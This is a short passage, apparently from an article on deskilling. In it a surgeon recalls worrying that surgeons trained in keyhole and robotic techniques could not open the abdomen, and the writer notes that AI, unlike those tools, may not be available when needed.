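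Some skills may not be worth maintaining. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, said at the event Tanner covered that he had once worried about younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. His example depends on the newer tools being available when a complication occurs, and an AI may not be available when it is needed.
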